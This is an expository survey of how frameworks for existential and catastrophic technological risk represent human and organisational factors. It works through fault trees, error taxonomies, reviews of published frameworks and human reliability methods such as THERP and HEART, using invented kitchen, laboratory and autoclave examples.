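# Human and organisational factors in frameworks for existential risk from technology

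## What are risk frameworks and human factors, and how can we tell whether one represents the other?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not it is existential. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence are the technologies that come up most often in discussions of both.

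All of these technologies involve people. Some design the warhead or store the virus sample, while others set the budget, write the procedure and decide which warnings deserve attention. Engineers call the whole arrangement a socio-technical system, meaning people, organisations, rules and machines whose interaction produces the outcome. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, emphasises this interaction. An engineer can understand a jumbo jet by taking it apart and studying each piece. Once a crew, an airline and a regulator are involved, the result depends on how each responds to the others, usually without any of them seeing the whole. "Human factors" means both the features of people and organisations that affect the result and the discipline that studies them.

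A risk framework is any structured account of how a catastrophe could happen. It may be a classification, a probability model or an organisation's safety policy, and all three have been applied to American nuclear weapons. Elise Rowan's chapter in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) classifies catastrophic incidents as accidental detonations, unauthorised launches, accidental launches or launches that leaders order on false information. The weapons laboratories use a probability model that combines the failure probabilities of a warhead's components. They check the total against the Walske criteria of 1968, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million once an accident such as a fire has happened. The government's safety policy requires every weapon system to have "positive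 measures", which are devices, design features or procedures in several layers, so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

### Three questions and a fault tree

Most quantitative work on risk starts from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the entire list:

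R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the more familiar formula, probability times consequence, because multiplying the two hides the difference between an unlikely catastrophe and a likely but smaller loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people and the certain death of a thousand people have the same product, but people would plan for them differently.

Two further features of the definition make it usable for events that have never occurred. First, it uses "probability" to mean a degree of confidence given what one knows, rather than a frequency from repeated trials. An analyst can therefore give a probability for nuclear war without a record of past nuclear wars. Second, it adds a line to the list for scenarios nobody has thought of, and requires a probability for that line too. Human behaviour probably accounts for many of these scenarios. An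 analyst can read the procedure and list the steps an operator might omit, but, as Rowan points out in Ahn and colleagues, the wrong things an operator might do instead are far too various to list.

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. One of its basic tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes through AND and OR conditions. Here is one for a fire in an ordinary kitchen at night:

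```
Fire reaches a sleeping household without warning
└── AND
    ├── A pan of oil catches fire
    └── The smoke alarm stays silent
        └── OR
            ├── The alarm is broken
            └── Someone has taken out the battery
```

The accident happens when there is a pan fire AND the alarm is silent, and the alarm is silent when it is broken OR has no battery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a pan fire in a given year is 1 per cent, that 5 per cent of alarms are broken and that 10 per cent have no battery. If these events are independent, the alarm is silent with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, and the yearly probability of the accident is 0.01 × 0.145, or roughly one in 690.

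The fire and the missing battery may well be related. People who fry a lot have more pan fires, and they also set off the alarm more often, get fed up and take out the battery. Suppose the battery is missing in half the homes where a fire breaks out. The alarm is then silent in 52.5 per cent of fires, and the probability of the accident is about one in 190, more than three times the first answer. Analysts call this dependence: one failure makes another more likely, so they can't find the probability of both by multiplying the separate probabilities. The arithmetic in the first version was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the cook's behaviour didn't link the two failures.

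### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Taking out the battery and forgetting the pan are both human failures, but of different kinds. The usual terms for these kinds come from the British psychologist James Reason, and Read and colleagues set them out in their review.

A *slip* is a good plan badly carried out, as when a cook means to turn off the front ring but turns the knob for the back one. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, as when the cook answers the door and forgets that the pan is on. In a *rule-based mistake*, the cook does what he intended, but the rule he follows is a bad one or does not fit the case. For example, he throws water on burning oil, which spreads the fire, because water works on burning paper. A *knowledge-based mistake* happens when a person has no rule to follow and must reason from an incomplete understanding. Someone who has never deep-fried anything, and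 who knows only how water behaves, concludes that oil that isn't bubbling can't be too hot. In a *violation*, a person deliberately breaks a rule but does not intend the harm that may result, as when someone takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off with every slice of toast.

These categories differ mostly in intention, which an observer can't see. A neighbour who finds the ring still burning doesn't know whether the cook turned the wrong knob, forgot, or left it on in defiance of a house rule. *Human error and models of behaviour* (Massaiu, 2006) adds that an action is an error only by comparison with some standard of correct performance, and that the same action can be exemplary in one situation and a gross mistake in another.

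These distinctions matter because different errors need different remedies. Teaching people about oil fires should prevent them from throwing water on one, but it won't stop them from turning the wrong knob. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a study based on nurses' own accounts, sixteen of the errors were slips or lapses and five were mistakes of knowledge or rule. One experienced nurse, who was busy, gave a patient his previous painkiller instead of the one a doctor had just switched him to. She knew what both drugs were, so a pharmacology course would not have prevented the error.

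Violations need particular care because breaking a rule sometimes keeps a system safe. Rowan notes in Ahn and colleagues that launch officers have departed from protocol after warnings of a nuclear attack because they judged the warnings false. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue from cases like this that designers and rule-writers work from an imagined version of the job, and that the people doing the job constantly adapt to cover the difference. They conclude that training, procedures and automation meant to eliminate this variability threaten something the system depends on. That is a fair warning against treating people purely as unreliable parts, but it doesn't tell an analyst which adaptations will turn out well and which, like the missing battery, will not.

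Failures also differ in when they do harm. An *active failure* does harm almost immediately, and the person who commits it is usually close to the accident, like the cook who forgets the pan. A *latent failure* is a weakness that design or management leaves in a system, and it does no harm until it combines with other failures. The manufacturer who put four identical knobs in a row committed one, and so did the landlord who screwed the smoke alarm to the wall above the toaster. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argued that several large technological accidents of the preceding years originated mainly in latent failures, committed long before anyone could have recognised an emergency. Each accident required many causes to coincide, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone.

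### Why "human error causes most accidents" says so little

Safety writers often attribute most accidents to human error. Rowan gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent for fields such as nuclear power and civil aviation. Rasmussen (1999) put the usual finding for industrial accidents at 70 to 80 per cent, and Read and colleagues found claims from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on the industry. Massaiu summarises the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel's survey of older incident studies, in which estimates ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent.

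Estimates of the share of accidents caused by human error run from 20 to 80 percent, too wide a range to be very useful. The estimates differ partly because they cover different industries and partly because they count different people. One study looks only at operators, for example, while another includes designers and maintenance staff. Massaiu thinks the estimates would still disagree after allowing for these differences, because researchers have never settled what "human error" means.

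Hollnagel has a more basic objection, which Rowan quotes from *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (Hollnagel, 2005). No system builds or maintains itself, and very few run themselves, so anyone who looks for a human in the events before a failure will find one. In the kitchen example, an investigator who stops at the first person finds the cook, while one who continues finds the landlord and then the designer of the knobs. Even a fire that began with a faulty wire can be traced to whoever installed it. If investigators go back far enough, the figure for human error is 100 per cent for every kind of accident, so a lower figure largely reflects where they chose to stop. An article in NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry publication, calls the statement that accidents are due to human failing "not so much untrue as unhelpful".

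The percentage of accidents in which people played a part also doesn't measure how reliable people are, because it leaves out the occasions when they did the same work without incident or stepped in and prevented an accident. Reliability at a task is measured by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error. This ratio is called the human error probability, and human reliability analysis is the set of methods for estimating it.

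The frequent crash landings of American B-17 bombers in the Second World War show how little the label "pilot error" explains. According to Read and colleagues, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who had joined the Army Air Force's medical laboratory in 1942, found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, and that busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. He attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge shape to the other. After this and similar work on cockpit controls, such errors virtually disappeared. Accident statistics could accurately have recorded the crashes as "pilot error", but that would have led the air force to retrain its pilots.

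### Four levels of representation

We should therefore ask how a framework describes people, not just whether it mentions them. A four-level scale makes frameworks easier to compare. We made this scale ourselves, and it is not established in the literature.

| Level | What the framework contains | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Nothing about the factor | The tree covers faulty wiring and gas leaks, and has no cook in it |
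| Named | A category, with no number and no cause | "Human error" appears in a list of causes |
| Given one probability | A single figure for all conditions | The battery is missing in 10 per cent of homes |
| Explained | Causes that someone could change | The alarm is above the toaster, so it sounds at breakfast, so people disable it |

Military practice has an example of each level. According to Rowan, the documents that list the environments an American warhead may meet between storage and use cover fire, explosion, vibration and temperature, but not necessarily the human actions that might cause these conditions. Her own classification names human error as a possible cause of an accidental launch but doesn't elaborate there. She cites a worked example by Niles Welch, published in 1998, that uses a single probability: a well-trained navy operator has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing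 a power button before the connections are properly seated. Chapanis's account of the B-17 switches is a full explanation, because it showed the air force what to change.

The scale applies to one factor at a time, so the same framework can score differently on different factors. For example, the official calculations include errors in making and testing American warheads as probabilities, but as far as Rowan could establish about a largely secret process, they may not include errors in handling the deployed weapons.

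A higher level is not automatically better. Welch gave no evidence for his figure of one in a million, and an unsupported number can do more harm than leaving the value blank, because the next analyst will multiply by it. An explanation can also be useful without a number. Read and colleagues cite some specialists who would rather have analysts identify possible errors and design against them than try to quantify them. Extra detail about people is worth adding if it changes an estimate or a decision.

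The toaster passes the test. If moving the alarm across the room cut the share of missing batteries in homes with fires from 50 per cent to 5, the chance of the accident would fall from about one in 190 to about one in 1,000, and the only expense would be two screws. Learning that the cook slept badly last night may well give the household reason to think a forgotten pan is more likely, but unless the effect is large enough to call for some other precaution, they should still just move the alarm.

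## How do general frameworks for existential risk represent people and organisations?

General frameworks for existential risk try to cover every threat, from asteroids to artificial intelligence, so that researchers can compare threats and decide where to spend effort. They are too broad to include details such as the layout of a control panel, but they all need to account for people, because people build most of the dangerous technologies and would have to respond to any disaster. The frameworks differ a good deal in where they place people.

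### Failures of prevention

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) splits every catastrophe into three parts: a critical system breaks down, a spread mechanism carries the damage around the world, and people fail to prevent or contain the catastrophe. A critical system is one that humanity needs to survive in its current form, such as food production. When a large asteroid hits, for example, the critical system is food production, the spread mechanism is a cloud of dust that blocks sunlight, and the failure is that nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid.

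Avin and colleagues place human factors among the failures of prevention, which they sort into four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond institutional. Short-term thinking can distort the judgement of a person or an institution, while unresolved political conflicts stop countries from cooperating. Their best example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved back and forth between the industry and its regulator. This counts as "explained" on the four-level scale because a government can assign supervision and promotion to different bodies.

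The rest of the classification rates only as "named". Avin and colleagues draw a grid that shows which critical systems eight scenarios would damage and how the damage would spread, but the grid leaves out human failures. They explain that adding these would mean splitting each scenario into many, and they leave that larger grid for later work. The current grid uses a single letter for a pandemic that began because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases and for one that began in a laboratory, although these are different policy problems.

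Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 article, borrow their structure from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in human society that lets the hazard cause damage, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, and it becomes a risk when people have built in an earthquake zone (exposure) and their buildings can't withstand it (vulnerability). Liu and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards and paid too little attention to the weaknesses that could let a smaller shock cause a civilisation to collapse.

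One framework divides vulnerabilities into four types. *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and air. *Passive* ones exist because nobody acted, such as the lack of a programme for deflecting asteroids. *Active* ones exist because people acted carelessly, as when every country grows the same few crops and one disease could destroy them all. *Intentional* ones serve somebody's purpose, as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret so that it can attack an enemy later. The last three types correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and they suggest different remedies. Passive vulnerabilities require building a missing defence, active ones require repairing a bad defence, and intentional ones require somebody to give up the benefit the weakness brings.

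Liu and colleagues also separate built, institutional and cultural weaknesses, and their institutional examples include perverse incentives and overconfidence about foreseeing risks. These examples are at least "named", and the incentives come close to "explained". Their table of vulnerabilities includes people who want to end the world but omits individual error, such as a competent person turning the wrong knob. The bodily facts it lists, such as ageing and the need for food, concern the whole species and do not cover the state of an operator on a night shift.

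### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the ways people could stop a disaster. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing recovery. A threat causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is

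p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of them halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a funder should ask which probability is cheapest to halve. They also conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split across all three layers, because cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

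People appear in the framework mainly in how it sorts threats by origin, which depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm and what they know. Harm caused by a small group is an "unseen risk" if nobody foresaw it, an "accident risk" if the group foresaw it but didn't intend it, and a "malicious risk" if they intended it. The escape of an engineered pathogen from an experiment is one example of an accident risk. Matching categories cover harm that takes millions of people to cause, such as climate change and war.

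The formula is correct even when the layers depend on each other, because g and e are conditional probabilities, so g is the chance of a global catastrophe given that prevention has failed. But an analyst can easily get g wrong by averaging it over laboratories instead of over escapes. In an invented example, half of all laboratories are in countries with careful governments, where the chance of a dangerous escape is 1 per cent and the chance that an escape spreads worldwide is 10 per cent. The other half are in countries with careless governments, where the figures are 9 and 50 per cent. Averaging each figure across the two groups gives c = 5 per cent and g = 30 per cent, which multiply to 1.5 per cent. The true average is 2.3 per cent. Nine escapes in ten happen under careless governments, which are also bad at containing them, so the correct g is 46 per cent.

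The same numbers show why an explanation is useful. If the careless governments became careful, both probabilities would fall together and the result would drop from 2.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An adviser who considered one layer at a time would miss much of that benefit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, which they discuss separately as "risk factors". These are conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken several defences at once. One of their examples is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off.

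### One escape in two frameworks

In a hypothetical accident, a technician is working with an influenza virus that her colleagues have engineered to spread more easily. Two safety posts are vacant, so she works alone. She tears a glove and doesn't notice. When she starts to cough, she keeps quiet because the laboratory suspended the last person who reported an exposure. No outside body has inspected it for years. The health ministry hears about a cluster of cases but waits two weeks before warning anyone, and by then airline passengers have carried the virus to forty countries.

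| Event | Avin and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| She tears a glove | Individual failure of skill | Accident risk, part of c |
| Two safety posts are vacant | Institutional failure of staffing | Part of c |
| She hides her cough for fear of punishment | Institutional failure of incentives | Part of c and g |
| Nobody inspects the laboratory | Failure of monitoring beyond the institution | Part of c |
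| The ministry waits two weeks | Institutional failure to contain the outbreak | Part of g |
| Passengers carry the virus abroad | Spread by a replicating organism and a transport network | Cascading risk, part of g |

Avin and colleagues list most of these failures for an accidental release: individual skill and perception of risk, bad incentives, too few staff, and weak monitoring and enforcement. Each needs a different remedy. The layered framework combines the glove, the vacancies and the missing inspections in c without distinguishing them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the threat of blame leads people to conceal dangers, but the classification has no category for concealment.

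However, a list of failures doesn't show how much each one matters. The scheme of Avin and colleagues doesn't connect the vacant posts to the torn glove, although a second person in the room might have seen the tear. It also gives no reason to fill the posts before arranging an inspection. The layered formula at least allows the two measures to be compared, because whichever reduces c by the larger proportion reduces the whole risk by that proportion, provided that g and e stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two schemes as complementary, which seems right for this scenario.

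### Motives and mistakes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) gives people a much larger part, but he focuses mostly on what they want. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half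 in world economic output that lasts over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

Two of his types of vulnerability concern incentives. In one, powerful actors gain from doing something hugely destructive, such as striking first in a nuclear war. In the other, many people each gain from doing a little damage, as with greenhouse gases. A third type depends on rare individuals. If a weapon is easy enough to make, somebody will use it, because a large population always includes someone angry, deluded or curious enough. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If a thousand people can make it, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 0.1 per cent. If a million can, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If ten million can, at least one of them is practically certain to be willing.

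Bostrom reaches the highest level of the scale for motives, because he identifies causes that governments could change through policing, international institutions or control of the technology. He gives less attention to mistakes. His remaining type is the technology with a hidden danger, which he illustrates with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The physicists assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, so they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom considers it lucky that physicists got this calculation wrong rather than the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

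Luck is a fair description, but a reliability analyst would also ask how often expert calculations contain an error of this size and who checked the assumption about lithium. In Reason's terms the error was a knowledge-based mistake, which organisations can take steps to prevent. The escaped influenza virus fits none of Bostrom's types very well, because the danger wasn't hidden and nobody wanted the outbreak. The closest match is a technology that powerful actors have incentives to pursue despite the risk, which would account for the experiment but not for the torn glove. Bostrom does recommend background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, but background checks are more likely to identify people with bad intentions than to prevent accidents like this one.

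Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, adds a danger that requires neither a black ball nor a villain. As technologies build on each other, civilisation comes to depend on more systems, any of which can fail. If it needs N systems and system i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If fifty systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 per cent. Manheim argues that organisations can compensate for fragile technology by sharing information, spreading out decisions and assessing risks better, but that the interaction between people and machines often multiplies the risk instead. His framework is one of the few general ones that also treat people as a source of safety. He doesn't quantify either effect, so organisations remain classified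 as "named".

### What goes into the numbers

The best-known figures for existential risk come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from engineered pathogens at one in thirty. These are Ord's own judgements, not the output of a model. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to risk research for forecasters and effective altruists, reports that researchers still disagree about them. Some find them a useful record of one careful person's views, accurate to within an order of magnitude, while others think they are guesses that look more scientific than they are.

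The one-in-30 figure for pathogens gives a single probability for the threat and none for the human factors within it. If every laboratory halved its rate of accidental escapes, the effect on that figure would depend on how much of the risk came from accidents. If accidents accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, it would fall to about one in 55. If they accounted for a tenth and deliberate attacks for the rest, it would fall only to about one in 32. A government can't tell from the single figure which case is closer to the truth, so the figure is little help in deciding what to spend on laboratory safety.

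Ord's method is common. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They found that 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They then informally rated the methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the available evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles what the assessor doesn't know), accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility (whether the results would help somebody choose a policy).

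| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Toy model (a few probabilities multiplied, or a simple extrapolation) | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

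Human factors are a large part of why the easy methods do badly. One toy model, used to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous, multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Both probabilities depend largely on what people and organisations do. According to Beard and colleagues, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this model, as did the virologist Ron Fouchier, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Since the arithmetic is trivial, the whole disagreement must come from the numbers they put in.

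A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. In the kitchen example, "someone here fries a lot" would have one arrow to the pan fire and another to the missing battery, so the calculation would correctly account for the dependence between the fire and the missing battery. An understaffed laboratory would likewise have arrows to the torn glove and the late report. Of the methods in the table, Bayesian networks are best suited to representing a human factor numerically at the "explained" level.

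A Bayesian network needs a probability for an event under every combination of its causes, so an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is scarce, the result can depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with. At the time of their review, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

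Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence. If an event has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that it won't happen in a century, and an analyst who counts only disasters would then conclude that the risk is zero. Counting near misses as well gives a better estimate. Records of near misses would be particularly valuable for human failures, because they can also show who noticed the problem and how.

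Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020). He argued that rigorous methods tend to be inaccessible, that better analyses will need large investments, and that researchers should design them to support decisions. In reply, Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but maintained that the field could easily improve both. Their review gives the example of training people to state their uncertainty reliably. Most people can learn to do this in a few hours with free tools, yet few of those who had published personal estimates said that they had done any such training.

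### Has the field ignored safety science?

Some critics see a more fundamental problem than the choice of method. In *Democratising Risk*, first published in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment" and so departs from best practice in disaster research and climate science. This argument is part of a wider criticism of the approach's ethical assumptions, but a reader can accept it without accepting the rest.

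Cooke similarly criticises effective altruists and forecasters, and describes in more detail what they miss. Disaster researchers usually add two factors to hazard, vulnerability and exposure: people's capacity to cope and their response to a disaster, which can make it worse. Many also use the "pressure and release" model, which traces an unsafe condition to its origins. In the technician's case, funders might reward quick publication (a root cause), so the laboratory takes on more experiments without hiring more safety staff (a dynamic pressure), and one person ends up alone with a dangerous virus (an unsafe condition). Disaster researchers developed the model for natural hazards such as earthquakes, and it contains no probabilities, but using it would put the scenario at "explained".

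Cooke also recommends research on why accidents happen in complex organisations and how some organisations avoid them. He supports his claim of neglect with conference lists of "areas of interest" that contain only hazards, and with Ximena Barker Huesca's then-unpublished survey of the field's key texts. He admits that an absence of sophisticated reasoning is hard to cite.

The published frameworks only partly support this criticism. Liu and colleagues took their basic equation from disaster studies. Avin and colleagues modelled their account of human failures on the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that 187 countries adopted in 2015. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend research on highly reliable organisations as a way to prevent accidents, and say that organisations must make sure warnings reach decision-makers. All three name institutional failure, but they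 took mostly vocabulary and advice from the neighbouring fields, and little of it has been used in the estimates. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is, still treats threats mainly one at a time, and later discusses how several might combine. For engineered pathogens, it cites Ord's estimate of one in thirty alongside another study that considers extinction from this cause extremely unlikely, and notes that robust estimates aren't possible.

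A further defence is that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deliberately chose a high level of abstraction to draw attention to the most important features of extinction risks. They expected their work to be most useful to people designing systems for comparing those risks. This is a reasonable defence of the classification, because a funder can see the case for spending on prevention, response and resilience without knowing why a glove tore. It works less well when someone fills in the formula, because c for a laboratory escape depends on how often staff make mistakes and how often anyone catches them, and the framework doesn't include a way to estimate either.

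## How does human reliability analysis estimate the chance of a mistake?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often staff make mistakes and how often somebody catches them. Engineers built the first methods for risk assessments of American nuclear power stations, and the most thorough test of HRA also used nuclear operators.

Take a laboratory that sterilises its infected waste in an autoclave, which kills microbes with pressurised steam. A technician loads the bags, selects the long cycle for waste and presses start. Afterwards she reads the printed record of the cycle, a colleague reads it too and signs it, and the bags go out with the ordinary rubbish. (The laboratory is imaginary, and so are its probabilities unless they come from a named method.)

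The analyst first breaks the job into steps and asks what could go wrong at each one. An *error of omission* means leaving out a required action, and an *error of commission* means doing something wrong or unnecessary. If the technician forgets to press start, the bags come out cold, and she will probably notice. If she selects the short cycle meant for glassware, the bags come out hot on the outside but still infectious in the middle, and they look just like sterile ones. Selecting the wrong cycle is therefore the more worrying error. The analyst calculates nothing at this stage, but any error missing from the list will not be assigned a probability later.

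### Two ways to get a number

The best-known early method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) of Sandia, an American government laboratory, described it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook provides tables of error probabilities for small actions such as reading a meter, turning a switch, reopening a valve or following a written procedure. The analyst splits a task into actions that match entries in the tables, then adjusts each probability for performance shaping factors such as stress, skill and poor labelling.

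Analysts arrange the steps of a task in a tree that branches into success and failure at every step, and they multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that path. Some branches represent recovery, where the operator or a checker notices an error and corrects it in time. THERP analysts estimate the chance of a missed recovery separately, so they can see whether a task is safe because people rarely make mistakes or because someone usually corrects them.

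Swain and Guttmann took their figures from power stations, simulators, factories, military records, experiments with artificial tasks and expert opinion. They thought the results should be good enough to compare arrangements within a plant and to make rough comparisons between plants, which is a much more modest claim than saying that a particular operator will fail three times in a thousand.

THERP takes a lot of work. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker because the analyst starts with the whole task. Jerry Williams introduced it in 1985. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic tasks, which Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reprint with their base probabilities:

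| Generic task, abridged | Base probability of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
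| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, done several times an hour by motivated experts with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisor | 0.00002 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

Next the analyst goes through 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply the chance of error by 17, shortage of time by 11, and a lack of independent checking by 3. Illness and lost sleep are near the bottom of the list, at about 1.2 each. The analyst judges what proportion of each maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

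human error probability = base × Π [(Mᵢ − 1) × Aᵢ + 1]

where Mᵢ is the multiplier for condition i, Aᵢ is the assessed proportion, and Π means that the brackets are multiplied together. If a condition is absent, A is 0 and its bracket equals 1, so it changes nothing.

Selecting an autoclave cycle is a routine, practised task, so the base is 0.02. Suppose the technician is slightly rushed, and the analyst assigns 10 per cent of the maximum for shortage of time. The procedure also calls the cycle "waste" while the button reads "P3", which the analyst counts as 25 per cent of the maximum for inconsistent displays and procedures, a multiplier of 3. The result is

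0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] × [(3 − 1) × 0.25 + 1] = 0.02 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.06

or about one load in seventeen. A second analyst who thought the technician was under half the maximum time pressure would get 0.18. A third might decide that the task was "fairly simple, done rapidly", with a base of 0.09, and would then count her haste twice if he also applied the multiplier for time.

The assessed proportion is the weakest part of the method, because it rests on the analyst's judgement. Aghaei and colleagues tried to improve it by weighting each expert's opinion by how confident the expert was, and applied this to electricians switching off a power line for maintenance. They checked the result with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer changes when the opinions change. Testing whether the opinions were right would require a count of the electricians' errors. The formula can also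 produce probabilities above 1. For example, a complex task under full time pressure comes to 0.16 × 11 = 1.76. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, treats any result above 1 as certain failure.

More evidence supports the multipliers, although it is patchy. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data on errors. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions as they were, raised the multipliers of the other six and added two conditions, including distraction, which can multiply the chance of error by up to 4. The multiplier for inconsistent displays, for example, rose from 1.2 to 3. With the old figure, the technician's result would have been 0.042.

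Bell and Williams sometimes kept a multiplier only because nobody had published anything to the contrary. For example, they found no systematic research on conflicts between short-term and long-term objectives, so they left that multiplier at 2.5. They raised the multiplier for unnecessary extra team members from 1.03 to 1.2 per person after finding one new study, in which learner drivers failed their test more often when another candidate was present. The review was not independent, because Williams was assessing his own method.

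### When one missed check makes the next more likely

Multiplying the chances that each of the two people reading the autoclave printout misses the wrong cycle gives the chance that both miss it only if their errors are independent. THERP includes a rule for when they aren't. Let k be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it. If the previous task has failed, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and replaces k with a larger number. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the five equations. The table applies them to three inspectors who examine the same part in turn, each with a k of 0.01 for missing a fault.

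| Dependence | Chance that a later check fails | With k = 0.01 | All three miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 28,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 4,400 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 390 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the probability is 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about 0.0026, more than 2,500 times the figure for independent checks. This is equivalent to assuming that a later inspector repeats the earlier failure half the time and checks independently the other half.

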